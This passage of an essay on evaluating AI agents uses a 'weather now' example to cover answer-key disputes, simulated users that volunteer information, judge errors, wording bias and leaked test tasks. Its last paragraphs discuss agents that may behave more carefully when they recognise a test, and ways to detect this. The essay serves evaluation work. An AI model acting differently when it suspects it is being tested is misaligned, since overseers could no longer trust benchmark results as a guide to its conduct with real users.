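Users may also define success differently from the test. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks. They considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33% of the officially successful ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, because they can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record. Similarly, a user who receives London's temperature labelled as Lisbon's may be satisfied.

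Some choices in the 20-cell key are debatable. It requires the agent to try a lookup before asking a question, but someone who values privacy might prefer the agent to ask. It also fails "7 degrees and cloudy" as an answer to a user who has just mentioned Lisbon, though leaving out the town does little harm there. To find such disputes, three people should fill in the key separately before any agent runs. If they still disagree after discussion, the tester can report scores under both a strict and a lenient key. If two agents rank differently under the two keys, the test hasn't settled which agent is better.

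A model can help find errors in an answer key. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes how GPT-5 checked 506 reference answers in another tool benchmark and suggested corrections, which a person accepted, declined or edited. The person didn't review the answers that GPT-5 considered correct, so any errors it missed would have remained. A tester should also review a random sample of those answers.

### When the simulated user helps too much

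Many benchmarks use a language model to play the user, and the choice of model can change the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent for 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated customer gave a name and phone number in its first message, despite instructions to wait until the agent asked for them.

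This fault lowered the success rate by only about four points on average, so a tester who looked only at success would miss it. But in successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call when the user had volunteered information. In a weather test, if the simulated user types "weather now, I'm in Lisbon", the agent no longer has to work out the location, which was the difficult part of the request.

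Agents often do worse with real people than with simulated users. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation could both underestimate and overestimate GPT-4o's success. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it never completed in simulation, and with 39.0% of them on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation.

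Telling the simulated user to behave more like a person may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In a "weather now" test, the opening message is fixed and a short program can supply the reply, so no simulated user is needed. The program answers "Lisbon" if the agent asks for a location and "I don't mind" if it asks about anything else. In some extra runs, the program should answer "here" instead of naming a town, because real users will do that too. For longer tasks that need a simulated user, the tester should check each transcript and repeat any run in which the simulated user gave the location before the agent asked.

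### When the judge is wrong

A model judge can be very accurate on a narrow question. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), people checked 100 of a judge's decisions, including whether a model's tool use had been necessary. They didn't know which model had produced the answer or what the judge had decided. They agreed with the judge in 98% of the cases from one system and 96% from another. That makes three errors in 100, though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 8%.

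Other judges miss errors that a program can detect. Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations in which the simulated user had failed to carry out a required action, such as changing a phone setting. In 20 of them, the judge had passed a criterion about that action. Judges can also be too generous about quality. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as considerably more human-like than the participants did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

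People should therefore score some of the runs without seeing the judge's verdict. They could reasonably score all 80 weather runs. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit spent about 11 minutes per run, and most weather runs contain only one or two tool calls.

In a larger test, the sample can be used to correct the total. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the runs that people consider good and 20% of those they consider bad. If it passes 65% of all runs, the estimated true rate is:

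(0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60

The tester needs these two error rates for each agent separately. A judge may be more lenient towards an agent that writes fluent but wrong answers, and using the same correction for every agent would then favour that one.

### Unnatural wording, leaked tasks and agents that recognise a test

Language models write short messages less often than hurried users do. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, 29% of people's messages were short, but only 1% of GPT-4o's were. A model asked to write weather requests might produce "Could you please tell me the current weather conditions?", which is clearer than "weather now".

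The way users write can also affect success. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Speech adds difficulty. In Sierra's voice tests, agents completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26 to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions.

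The test should use requests collected from a varied group of people, worded as they would normally send them, such as "weather rn", "is it raining" and "do i need a coat". Each wording should run under the same test conditions, so that a difference in score comes from the wording and not from the available clues. "Do i need a coat" needs its own answer key, because a temperature alone doesn't answer it.

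Leaked tasks can make an agent look better than it is. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all results for one agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Test tasks can also end up in a model's training data. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because it was released in May 2024, a month before tau-bench.

Anthropic's public documentation includes a request similar to "weather now", so a model may have learned to ask "Which city?" in that one situation without learning to notice missing locations in general. The test should therefore include other requests that depend on location, such as "pharmacy open now" and "sunset today", with matching tools. If an agent asks which city the user means for the weather but guesses the location for the pharmacy, it has probably learned only the example. The tester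 should also keep some wordings private and change the towns and temperatures between rounds. Liu and colleagues built a program that generates new pairs of tasks for this purpose, and three reviewers each judged 94 to 98% of a sample to be well designed.

An agent that recognises it is in a test may also behave differently, perhaps more carefully than it does with real users. None of these studies measured whether this recognition changes how often an agent asks questions, but merely describing the user as busy in a prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask far less often, so suspecting a test might have an effect too.

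The agent could recognize this as a test from the fixed temperatures, since 7 degrees in Lisbon and 26 in Oslo is an odd combination. A more realistic version would use recorded readings from a day when the towns had clearly different temperatures. The system prompt and tool descriptions should come from the real product. If the agent's reasoning is visible, the tester can search it for remarks about being tested, although finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test.

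Running the cells again with a line that says "this is a test" only partly shows whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent then asks more questions, it does. If nothing changes, recognition may have no effect, or the agent may have already recognised the test without the added line. A better check is to compare how often it asks questions in the test with how often it does so on real requests that had the same clues and tools, taken from logs that users have agreed to share. If it asks for a missing location in 90% of test runs but only 50% of real conversations, the test score doesn't reflect how the agent behaves with users.
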